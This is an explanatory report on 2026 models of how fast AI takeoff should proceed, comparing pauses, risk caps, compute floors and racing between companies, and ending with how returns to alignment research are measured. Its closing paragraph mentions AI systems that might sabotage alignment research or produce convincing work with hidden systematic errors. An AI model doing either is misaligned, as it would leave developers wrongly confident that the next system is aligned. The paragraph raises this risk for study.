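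Customers get no service for the first 30 months. Gan values a month of service by the square root of compute times model quality. By that measure, customers lose 13 percent of what they would have received over five years, and all of what they would have received over the first two. The five-year loss looks small because compute and model quality grow so fast that five years of service are worth almost 14 times as much as the first two years. The table compares this version of the policy with two others in which customers lose less.

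| Policy | Months of learning first | Later shares: capability, safety, customers | Minimum productivity | Risk at fitted productivity | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spare compute to safety | 12 | 12.5%, 87.5%, 0% | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| Usual safety share | 12 | 12.5%, 5%, 82.5% | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |
| Cheapest policy if a is at least 1 | 7.5 | 21%, 40%, 39% | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

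Good evidence about safety productivity is therefore valuable to customers. If a regulator knows that a is at least 1, it can keep both promises while customers lose less than a third of what they would lose if it had to allow for a value as low as 0.69.

Compute growth leaves a larger share for customers. If compute stayed constant, the replay in the least demanding policy would take 50 percent of it instead of 21, and customers would get 10 percent instead of 39. But the model assumes that compute grows 32-fold over 30 months, even in the strictest version, where the company has no customers to pay for it. Gan notes that one leading AI company gets most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips. Such commitments would help for a while, but a company without sales for two and a half years would still need money from a government or very patient investors.

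The policy also depends on safety knowledge from the start of takeoff still protecting against the much more capable systems at the end. If half of that knowledge loses its value during takeoff, the minimum productivity rises from 0.69 to 1.07, and the policy fails at the fitted value. In that case a later pause can work better, especially if stronger models also make safety research more productive.

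### The pacing options in the model

Gan also simulates the options from the AI Futures post and two variants that move compute into safety research. The table shows how much each changes the 75 percent risk, in percentage points. Gan adjusted each one to cause a year of delay, except the last, which causes none.

| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of fitted productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | −59 | −15 |
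| Pause, with freed compute going to safety | −55 | −21 |
| Pause, with all compute going to customers | −12 | −6 |
| Risk cap | −11 | +25 |
| Model lag | −7 | +12 |
| More safety research, paid for by customers | −29 | −7 |

The rules that put compute into safety research early do best. A risk cap and a model lag slow the company mainly late in takeoff, when each extra month with a dangerous system adds a lot of state hazard. If safety research is weak, those months do more harm than good. This ranking counts against the cap that AI Futures preferred, but the simulated company responds to the cap only by slowing down and moving the freed compute to safety. AI Futures wanted a cap mainly because a company might respond by withdrawing a model or switching to a safer design, which the simulated company never does.

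The compute floors in the table leave 7.7 percent of compute for capability research. If capability research gets only 5 percent, as in the AI Futures example, takeoff ends about 15 months late under Gan's equations, which is a longer delay than the lead allows.

### A slower takeoff and a lower starting risk

In an appendix, Gan repeats the analysis with a 36-month takeoff. Forecasts from the AI Futures Model for the length of this period have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

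| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Final state hazard, as a multiple of the cap | 57 | 254 |
| Minimum learning time | 17.2 of 30 months | 24.1 of 48 months |
| Minimum productivity for any policy | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Minimum productivity for learn-then-replay | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Risk at that productivity | 8% | 7% |
| Five-year services lost | 13% | 43% |
| Five-year services lost, cheapest policy at a = 1 | 4.1% | 6.1% |

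Both promises become slightly easier to keep, but customers lose far more under the strictest version of learn-then-replay because they now wait until month 48 of the 60. Gan's other comparisons keep their direction, except for the risk cap at half the fitted productivity, which raises risk by 6.6 percentage points in the shorter takeoff and lowers it by 0.3 points in the longer one.

Doubling the length of takeoff has little effect because Gan's appendix keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent in both cases. A slower takeoff gives a company twice as long to do safety research, so the risk can stay the same only if its systems are much more dangerous to begin with. If the systems were equally dangerous in both cases and the cap were the same, the minimum productivity would fall to 0.36, as in the earlier table. Lifland's argument that slow takeoff may go with hard alignment gives some reason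 to expect a figure between 0.36 and 0.50.

Gan also runs the model with a full-speed risk of 25, 10 or 5 percent instead of 75. The minimum productivities stay at exactly 0.57 and 0.69 because Gan lowers the cap in proportion, to 0.0102 a month for a 25 percent risk and 0.0018 for a 5 percent one. If the cap stayed at 0.0492, the minimum productivity for any policy would, by the same arithmetic, fall to about 0.35 at a starting risk of 25 percent and 0.21 at 10 percent.

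### Who should give up the compute

Cotra wants companies to take labour for safety from capability research. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares this with taking compute from customers. The equations and the example are the same, but the regulator now limits customers' losses to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during takeoff, or about two months' worth.

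Taking compute from customers causes no delay. Within the limit, the company can raise the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent, which lowers the risk from 75 to 58 percent. The risk falls further, to 51 percent, if safety starts with more than a third of compute and drops back to 5 percent halfway up the capability range. Early spending works better because early safety research protects against more of the later hazard, and customers lose less when models are still weak and compute is scarce. With a starting risk of 25 percent, the same approach lowers the risk to 14 percent.

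Taking compute from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the company reaches each capability level. In the example, a percentage point of compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers, even though the company also spends longer exposed to state hazard. But each point delays the end of takeoff by 0.11 months, so customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research frees up when takeoff ends.

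Whether compute for safety should come from customers or capability research depends on how much compute customers can use after takeoff. If they can use all of it, taking compute from customers removes about a third more hazard for the same loss of services, while if they can use none, taking it from capability research removes about a third more. The two sources are equally good when customers receive 63.5 percent of compute after takeoff. At this budget, the choice of source matters less than spending early, because also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point.

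Takeoff length hardly affects the break-even point, which is 60.6 percent for a 9-month takeoff and 60.9 percent for a 36-month one. In a longer takeoff, each cut to capability research causes more months of delay, but taking compute from customers instead also deprives them of services for longer.

The answer can also reverse depending on capability research's share of compute and how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. If capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute at full speed, cutting it always sacrifices less than taking compute from customers. In its accounts for the first half of 2026, Anthropic attributes at most 27 percent of its compute spending to paying customers. The other 73 percent includes free users and the company's own use as well as research, so capability research's share could be above or below 64 percent. Gan uses a square root for the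 value of service to customers. With a fourth root, cutting capability research always sacrifices less, and with an exponent of 0.75, taking compute from customers does. Gan calls this exponent a choice about how to value services, not an estimate.

A regulator may have to fix the compute shares before anyone knows how safety research works. Gan tests 13 possibilities and finds that committing early adds at most 0.15 percentage points of risk at this budget, as long as safety research doesn't also advance capability. If it does, the added risk can reach 5.9 points. For this kind of rule, learning how far safety research speeds up capability would be more useful than measuring safety productivity more precisely.

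### Limits

Both are working papers from late 2026 that have not gone through peer review. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code. Gan reports checking all the output. The minimum-time result is easy to verify by hand, but the simulated comparisons between rules depend on the code.

Gan lists several limits of the model. Compute grows at the same rate regardless of regulation, and the company always complies. China appears only as a fixed deadline, though a separate paper by Gan lets companies race one another. The model assumes that assessors can measure hazard and can tell safety research from capability research. Step hazard is proportional to speed, so catching up quickly after a pause carries no extra penalty. In the baseline, danger also ends when takeoff does, for instance because the final system is still under control and helps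 to align its successors.

The regulator would also need to know that safety productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value before promising both limits. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard.

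## What a month of delay is worth early and late in takeoff

A regulator that can delay AI development by only about a year has to choose when to use that time. AI Futures Project would save most of the delay for late in takeoff. Gan starts from the same worked example, an 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and finds that the earliest months of delay are worth the most.

### The case for late delay

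AI Futures Project makes its argument while comparing a cap on monthly risk with a rule that holds capability research to a fixed share of compute. Under a fixed share, most of the extra time comes at low capability. Gan's equations give the same result. If capability research gets 7.7 percent of compute, the end of takeoff is delayed by 12 months, and about 11 of those months accumulate before capability is halfway to its final level.

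The group thinks early takeoff is the wrong time to delay. Going too fast is more dangerous near the end of takeoff, and a month of delay is also more useful then, because the company has smarter AI systems to help with alignment and governance. The company should therefore move ahead early on as long as it can show that doing so is safe, which leaves more time with capable systems. Bostrom's multiphase model, which includes a burst of safety progress once AGI exists, rests on a similar idea.

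The same post gives some reasons to slow down earlier. If a company can't protect its models from theft, spending more time at low capability leaves rivals less to steal. A government that plans to wait until takeoff begins may also change its mind, or may not agree that takeoff has begun until more dangerous systems already exist.

### The value of a month

Gan inserts a pause into the full-speed path. Capability stays constant during the pause while safety research continues. Afterwards the company advances at its old pace and gives any spare compute to customers. The value of the pause depends on three quantities:

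- m, the safety knowledge gained per month, which is 0.086 at the fitted productivity and the usual safety share
- A, the hazard still ahead, meaning the cumulative hazard from the start of the pause to the end of takeoff
- w, the hazard of standing still, meaning the monthly state hazard of the current system

A short pause of Δ months adds w · Δ to cumulative hazard. It also adds m · Δ of safety knowledge, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−mΔ), or roughly 1 − mΔ, and so removes m · A · Δ. The net amount of hazard removed per month of pause is

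v = m · A − w

At the start of takeoff, all the hazard is ahead, so A is 1.386. The first system is fairly safe, so w is 0.002. A month of delay therefore reduces cumulative hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. The table applies the formula to later dates. Its last column shows how productive safety research would have to be, relative to the start of takeoff, for a month of delay at each date to give the same reduction.

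| Month | Capability reached | Hazard still ahead | Hazard removed by a month of research | Hazard of standing still | Net value | Productivity needed to match month 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 1 |
| 6 | 10% | 1.34 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 29% | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 49% | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 1.9 |
| 17 | 75% | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 5.3 |

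The value of a month of delay reaches zero near month 15.9, when a month with the current system adds about 0.08 to cumulative hazard, as much as a month of research removes. After that, the current system becomes more dangerous each week, and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. Gan therefore agrees with AI Futures Project that danger is greatest late in takeoff, but treats this as a reason not to delay at that stage.

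The first year matters less to this dispute than the last three months. At month 12, nearly 90% of the hazard is still to come, and a month of delay is worth three quarters as much as at the start.

The turning point also depends on what the company does with its compute during the pause. If compute from capability research goes to safety, safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast, and the value starts at 0.255 and stays positive until month 16.7. If all compute goes to customers, the value turns negative at month 14.8. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that a slight slowdown spread over the whole of takeoff is worth 0.083 a month. Delay helps in this model because the most dangerous systems come last. The same paper shows that if state hazard were equal at every capability level and there were no step hazard, slowing down would only add risk.

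The later months of a long pause are worth less because earlier research has already removed some of the hazard. A 12-month pause at the start counts as 7.48 months and removes 0.875 of cumulative hazard (7.48 × 0.117). The model shows how the value of delay changes with its date, but it is not independent evidence that early delay works, since Gan fitted m to produce that effect.

### If better AI makes safety research more productive

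The baseline keeps safety productivity constant, which leaves out the second reason for late delay. Gan therefore also lets it triple during takeoff.

Early knowledge may also become obsolete. A method for monitoring the first system might not work on one with a different design. To include this, Gan subtracts a loss that is proportional to both the stock of knowledge and the speed of capability growth:

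dS/dt = σ(F) · y(s) − d · S · dF/dt

Here σ(F) is the productivity of safety research at capability F, y(s) is the effect of the safety share s, and d sets the rate at which knowledge stops being useful. At d = 0.69, half of the knowledge from the start of takeoff is still useful at the end.

The table shows how much a 12-month pause lowers the 75 percent risk if the compute from capability research goes to safety.

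| Safety productivity at the end of takeoff | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Reduction if the pause starts at month 0 | Reduction if it starts at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
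| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

The best time to start the delay changes substantially only when research is more productive and knowledge also becomes obsolete. If all knowledge lasts, a year of research at the start removes 89 percent of later hazard, so higher productivity can remove little more. Obsolescence leaves more of the hazard for more productive research to remove.

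Even then, choosing the best start instead of month 0 gains only 3.1 points. Month 9.2 is also not very late in takeoff, because although it is halfway through the 18 months, capability has covered only 18 percent of its range and about 94 percent of the hazard is still ahead.

A short pause leaves much more hazard in place than a long one, so its value depends more on safety productivity. By the formula for v, if that productivity triples and all knowledge lasts, a one-month pause at the usual safety share works best around month 11, when it removes roughly a tenth more hazard than at the start. If safety productivity instead rises tenfold, as capability productivity does in the model, a short pause is worth most around month 15.5, at about 0.23 a month, twice its value at the start. So if a regulator has only a few weeks of delay to use and AI helps both kinds of research equally, the case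 for late delay is considerably stronger than the table suggests. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* similarly advises spending safety compute early unless safety productivity rises fast.

A slower takeoff also favours waiting. In a 36-month takeoff where half of early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best month to start is 21.3 if productivity is constant and 26.1 if it triples. In the second case, waiting increases the reduction from 43.8 to 50 points. But capability is only about a quarter of the way up its range at month 26, because much of a slow takeoff passes at low capability.

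### How a cap on monthly risk changes the best date

Starting a pause on the date that minimizes total risk may still let monthly risk exceed a set cap. To stay under the cap, the pause has to begin before monthly risk reaches it, and research during the pause has to produce enough knowledge to keep the risk from every later system below it.

Gan applies both conditions to the version with tripled productivity and half of early knowledge obsolete. With a cap of 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause produces too little lasting knowledge to protect against the final systems, and a later one starts after the cap has been breached. The best start within that window is month 13.5, which lowers total risk by 43.2 points. Without the cap, the best start is month 9.2, which lowers it by 47.9 points, so the cap raises total risk by 4.7 points.

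A looser cap of 0.30 allows any start from month 8.5 to 16.7, and month 9.2 is again the best. At the much tighter cap of 0.0492 from Gan's main results, no start date works, because even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months. These results apply to a company that returns to its usual safety share after the pause. A company that kept more compute in safety research would have more start dates to choose from.

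### Compute that builds up during a pause

So far we have assumed that the company resumes at its old pace after a pause. But in Gan's model, compute quadruples during a year's pause, so a company that returns to its usual research share at first advances twice as fast as it did before. A 12-month pause at the start of takeoff then delays the end by only 5.2 months.

To isolate the effect of faster progress, Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing. Waiting a year with the first system adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard. The company then spends less time with each of the more dangerous systems that follow, which subtracts 0.201. Overall, the risk falls by 4.7 percentage points.

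A pause removes about the same amount of risk whenever it starts, but the risk added by waiting grows as systems become more dangerous. The two amounts are equal for a pause that starts at month 12.8, and a pause that starts at month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points. In a 36-month takeoff, the two are equal for a pause that starts at month 30.

The benefit depends on the assumption that step hazard is the same at any speed. If step hazard per month instead grows with the square of speed (z = 2 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms), then in Gan's equations the rush after an early pause adds about 0.29 to step hazard, and the pause raises the risk from 75 to about 78 percent. The pause leaves the risk unchanged when z is about 1.6. AI Futures Project has a similar worry that compute left unused under an international agreement could be "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff once the agreement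 ends.

Rapid catch-up also leaves less time for safety research between capability levels. At the fitted productivity, a year-long pause at the start leaves a 15 percent risk if the company resumes at its old pace. A pause that starts at month 1.5 leaves a 20 percent risk if the company returns to its full research share. Both risks are far below 75 percent, so the extra compute is a better reason to limit speed after an early pause than to reject the pause.

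When rival countries agree to pause, growing compute also makes cheating faster. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a country six months behind the leader that secretly breaks the agreement. It could catch up with the paused leader in 12 months if it started cheating when the pause began, but in 5.7 months if it started two years later. The leader therefore has less time to notice and respond as the pause goes on.

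### If danger continues after takeoff

The baseline includes no hazard after takeoff ends, which makes late research look less useful. If the final system is still dangerous, knowledge gained in month 17 also protects people after takeoff.

In one version, Gan lets the final system's state hazard continue and fall gradually as safety research goes on. The total risk stays at 75 percent, but about five sixths of the cumulative hazard now comes after takeoff. By the formula for v, a month of delay is worth 0.119 at the start, 0.114 at month 12 and 0.079 at month 17, and its value reaches zero only at the end. Delay is still slightly better early than late, but late delay no longer does harm.

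The baseline can't be used to judge the group's own international plan. As Gan describes the plan, the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040 at the level of top human experts, which is where takeoff ends in the model. Under the baseline's assumptions, no danger would be left for that pause to reduce.

Gan also tests the pacing rules under different assumptions. Compute floors slow a company earlier in takeoff than the risk cap and the model lag do. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off the 75 percent risk when it causes a year of delay.

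| Assumption | Compute floors | Risk cap | Model lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.6 | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| Safety productivity triples | 63.2 | 65.0 | 18.9 |
| Half of early knowledge becomes obsolete | 47.2 | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| Safety research speeds up as compute grows | 70.9 | 73.7 | 36.0 |
| A quarter of the hazard comes after takeoff | 60.3 | 19.8 | 12.4 |
| The final system's state hazard continues | 64.3 | 52.3 | 29.8 |

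The cap does slightly better than the floors if safety research improves with AI or with compute. Its poor result in the baseline also depends on how productive safety research is. If that research were 50% more productive throughout takeoff, the cap would lower the risk by 60.1 points instead of 10.5. The compute floors lower the risk by at least 47 points in every row, so they are the safer choice for a regulator that doesn't know which assumption is right. That advantage may grow if another country keeps racing. Gan finds that the cap and the lag can then raise global risk, because the follower can catch up with the leader at high capability.

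### Observations that would decide between the two views

The most useful thing to measure is how much more productive safety research becomes as AI improves. Researchers could plant faults in test systems and time how long teams take to find and fix them with each new generation of AI. If safety research becomes about twice as productive between the start of takeoff and month 15, a short delay at month 15 is worth as much as one at the start. For a delay at month 17 to be worth as much, productivity would have to rise fivefold. The test should count faults removed rather than papers written, since AI could easily multiply the number of safety papers without making anything safer.

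Researchers could measure obsolescence by testing old safety methods on new models. If most still work, early research keeps its advantage. Frequent failures would favour waiting, but mainly if safety research is also becoming more productive.

Incident records could show how much of the danger is state hazard. Delay late in takeoff does a lot of harm if dangerous behaviour continues at a steady rate for as long as a system is in use, but much less if most incidents occur during or soon after training. If state hazard made up a tenth of the total hazard in Gan's model instead of half, a month of delay at month 17 would be worth about 0.02 instead of −0.13.

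The records could also show whether companies have more incidents per unit of progress when they move faster. This would test the group's claim that speed itself is more dangerous late in takeoff, which the model excludes by assumption. When state and step hazard are equal, slowing down lowers total hazard without help from safety research only if z is above 2. AI Futures Project already wants companies to share details of safety incidents with outside assessors.

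Evidence about the final systems will come late, but a regulator can wait for some of it before starting a pause. In the baseline, with the usual safety share and a return to the old pace afterwards, a year's pause starting at month 0 leaves a 40 percent risk, and one starting at month 12 leaves a 52 percent risk. A pause starting at month 17 leaves a higher risk than no pause.

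## Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman: when rivals set the pace

A regulator can time a pause only if companies have to obey it. Otherwise each company takes its rivals into account when choosing its own pace and safety share. Gan's pacing model represents this rivalry only as a fixed one-year limit on delay. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; published in a journal in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked how much safety a team gives up when others are trying to finish first.

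Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model n teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

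µ determines how much a team gains by dropping precautions. Dropping them all adds 1 to its score. At µ = 1, that is enough for the least capable team to match the most capable one, but at µ = 6 it closes only a sixth of the gap.

### Two teams

Suppose neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, so both choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or s · e. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the cost are equal when

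s · e / µ = 1/2, or s = µ / (2e)

With µ = 1 and e = 1, a team at s = 0.6 that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.006 and loses 0.005, so both teams keep cutting. They stop at s = 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50 percent. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. A team with no rivals would choose full safety.

The answer changes if both teams know that one leads by Δ. The second team can win only by setting its safety at least Δ below the leader's safety s, for a payoff of at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. It therefore stays out of the race if the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e. At e = 1, a team leading by 0.3 can set its safety at 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the lead raises that chance to 85 percent, while halving the enmity instead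 lowers it to 40 percent.

The model doesn't include time, but a lead measured in months fits into it easily. Suppose full precautions would delay the leader by six months. At e = 1, a two-month lead would let the leader take a third of them. If AI labour cut the delay to two months, the same lead would allow full precautions. A fast takeoff therefore leaves less room for safety if precautions take a fixed amount of serial time, but not necessarily if AI labour shortens them.

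### Number of teams, enmity and information

The table gives the chance of disaster from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
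| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk or leaves it at zero, and so does a larger µ. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but in the last two rows, where each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two. This is because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

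In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone could do much to control what teams know, and they note that secrecy can prevent the trust that agreements need. They prefer to reduce enmity through joint projects and shared aims, to merge teams, and to steer research towards methods where taking risks brings little advantage.

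In this model, safety is only a precaution that slows a team down. Teams don't accumulate safety knowledge, and each team chooses once, without being able to respond to the others. The 2026 models relax these assumptions in different ways.

### Splitting resources between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI's arrival. If a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom.

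When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a disaster caused by another firm, so it may as well try to win. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, suggests that this helps explain why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in development.

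Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers doom risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more. With few firms, AGI can arrive both sooner and more safely because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. If automated research labour works like any other resource, an abundance of it would help in a race between a few firms and do harm in a crowded one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see merit in consolidation, binding commitments to caution and a public project that puts safety first, while limits on compute could backfire when there are few firms.

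### How a race sets the length of takeoff

Gan's companion paper puts competing companies into the same takeoff equations as the pacing model. Each company chooses a constant share of its compute to devote to capability research, and a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them. Arriving first makes a company more likely to win a commercial prize, but doesn't guarantee it. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize against a rival by 2.5.

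A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes at least this much cumulative hazard:

N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start matters, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the company needs a reduction of 0.083. A rule that sets the same pace for everyone needs a reduction of only 0.0025, because it gives no company a head start and reflects the whole industry's hazard, whereas each racing company counts a third of the hazard it adds.

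| Case | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing companies | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
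| Three companies, common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The second row is not evidence for an 18-month takeoff, because Gan chose κ to reproduce that figure. The 69-month figure is also hard to take literally, because compute would grow almost 3,000-fold in that time while companies devoted nearly none of it to better models, and no foreign rival would overtake them. The last row, which stays within the limit on delay, is a better guide to what a common rule could achieve.

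Gan fixes the safety share at 5 percent instead of letting companies choose it. Companies in this model earn nothing from serving customers, so if they could choose, they would move that compute into safety. The model therefore can't show whether competition reduces safety budgets, only what happens when someone imposes a larger one. At a safety share of 10 percent, the three companies raise capability research from 50 to 59 percent of compute, and the risk falls from 75 to 67.5 percent. At 25 percent, capability research takes all the remaining compute, and the risk is still 54 percent.

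Companies speed up because a month of delay removes less risk when systems are safer. They also speed up if safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, so the risk falls only to 66 percent instead of the 63 percent it would reach at an unchanged pace. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan concludes that the accord could lower risk but would not slow the race.

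### Racing in a shorter takeoff

A short takeoff makes the companies in Gan's model race harder. The table holds κ fixed and varies how long takeoff would last if capability research got half of compute.

| Takeoff at a 50% research share | Share the companies choose | Actual takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7 months | 77% |
| 18 months | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
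| 36 months | 33% | 39.2 months | 66% |

Gan again sets the risk to 75 percent when the research share is 50 percent, so a nine-month takeoff is more dangerous per month than an 18-month one. The danger ends when takeoff does, so finishing a month sooner avoids more of it in the nine-month case. At a 50 percent share, a month of delay adds 0.064 of hazard through longer exposure in the nine-month case, compared with 0.026 in the 18-month case. The benefit from extra safety knowledge is about 0.11 in both.

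Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach the opposite conclusion, that greater danger makes companies slow down. In their model, safety advances at a fixed speed g whatever the companies do, and disaster can strike only while the more capable of two companies has capability beyond what safety can handle. Racing doesn't end the danger, because it pushes capability ever further past that level.

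A company's profit grows at the rate α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks at the rate β for each unit of its rival's. A constant hazard h applies whenever capability is ahead of safety. Two companies whose capability starts level with safety can both race at full speed v, or both match safety's speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Racing together adds (v − g)(α − β) to profit growth, so both companies are better off pacing if h is higher than that. Against a rival that always races, slowing down reduces a company's profit growth by (v − g)α, so mutual racing can't be sustained once h exceeds that amount. When h is between these two limits, either mutual racing or mutual pacing can be sustained.

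Fudenberg and Koh set v to 1. The table also includes v = 2, using their example values α = 2 and β = 1.

| Full speed (v) | Speed of safety (g) | Pacing can't last if h is below | Racing by both can't last if h is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

At h = 1.2, only pacing can last in the first row. If AI doubles the speed of capability research alone, only racing can last. If it doubles the speed of both capability and safety research, either can last, so even equal acceleration weakens the case for restraint. Faster safety progress alone strengthens that case, contrary to Gan's result that companies respond to better safety research by racing harder.

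The companies also have to slow down early enough. If capability is already far ahead of safety, waiting for safety to catch up means giving up growth and staying at risk for a long time, so the leader prefers to keep racing. A fast takeoff could take the companies past that point before they agree to slow down.

### Close rivals, hidden progress and restraint

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a small lead is dangerous because the leader could lose it by taking precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a leader near the safety threshold may slow down and let its rival catch up, after which both advance only as fast as safety progress allows. This works only if the rival then slows down too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it would. Unsafe choices in the experiment brought a higher immediate payoff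 and faster progress, but raised a participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Participants who had fallen behind were more likely to make these choices. However, the setback affected only the participant who took the risk, so the experiment didn't test whether the prospect of a shared disaster would restrain people.

Information also has different effects in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to what they see. If internal progress stays hidden for six months and keeping pace with safety means working at half speed, a company that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, companies keep pacing themselves only if the delay is short enough.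 Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour revealing progress before deployment, for instance through outside evaluators who work inside the companies. They seem right if takeoff lasts long enough for rivals to react, but a six-month delay would hide the whole race in a takeoff that lasts only a few months.

Gan also considers companies that publish all their capability findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each company's research raises the hazard for a frontier they all share, so they slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late and leave some research out. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which Gan's model ignores.

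UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model the effect is limited. If one of three companies cuts its capability research to the common rule's 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent. That drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three companies.

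Rivals may even speed up. Gan finds that they respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what a company would be worth without it, where N is the number of companies. With two companies any prize is enough, with three it must exceed three times that value, and with four, eight times.

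## What is known about the returns to alignment research

A slowdown only gives safety research more time, so its value depends on what that research achieves. So far the models have used guesses and made-up examples for how much it would achieve. In 2026, several groups tested how well AI systems do research, and their results are relevant to some of the models' inputs.

### How other fields measure returns

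To estimate the returns to research, r, economists compare how fast a field's output grows with how fast its research input grows. Computer chips are a standard example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, which is growth of about 35 percent a year in logarithmic units. Charles Jones and three other economists estimated that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research input grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing 35 by 7 gives r = 5.

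AI software also has an agreed measure of output, but published estimates of r still differ by a factor of nine, partly because nobody outside the AI companies knows how much research labour and compute they used.

### Why alignment has no agreed measure

The models require an estimate of how far research lowers the hazard from systems more capable than any that exist today. Nobody can observe that hazard, so researchers have to use a proxy, and their choice of proxy can determine the estimate. Suppose the number of safety researchers grows by 25 percent a year. The same research would give an r of about 3 if measured by the failure rate on a popular benchmark that halves every year, but about 0.6 if measured by a rate of serious incidents in real use that halves only every five years.

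The number of papers or solved problems can also rise without any improvement in safety. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues worry that even AI systems that don't sabotage research could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident that the next system was aligned when it wasn't.

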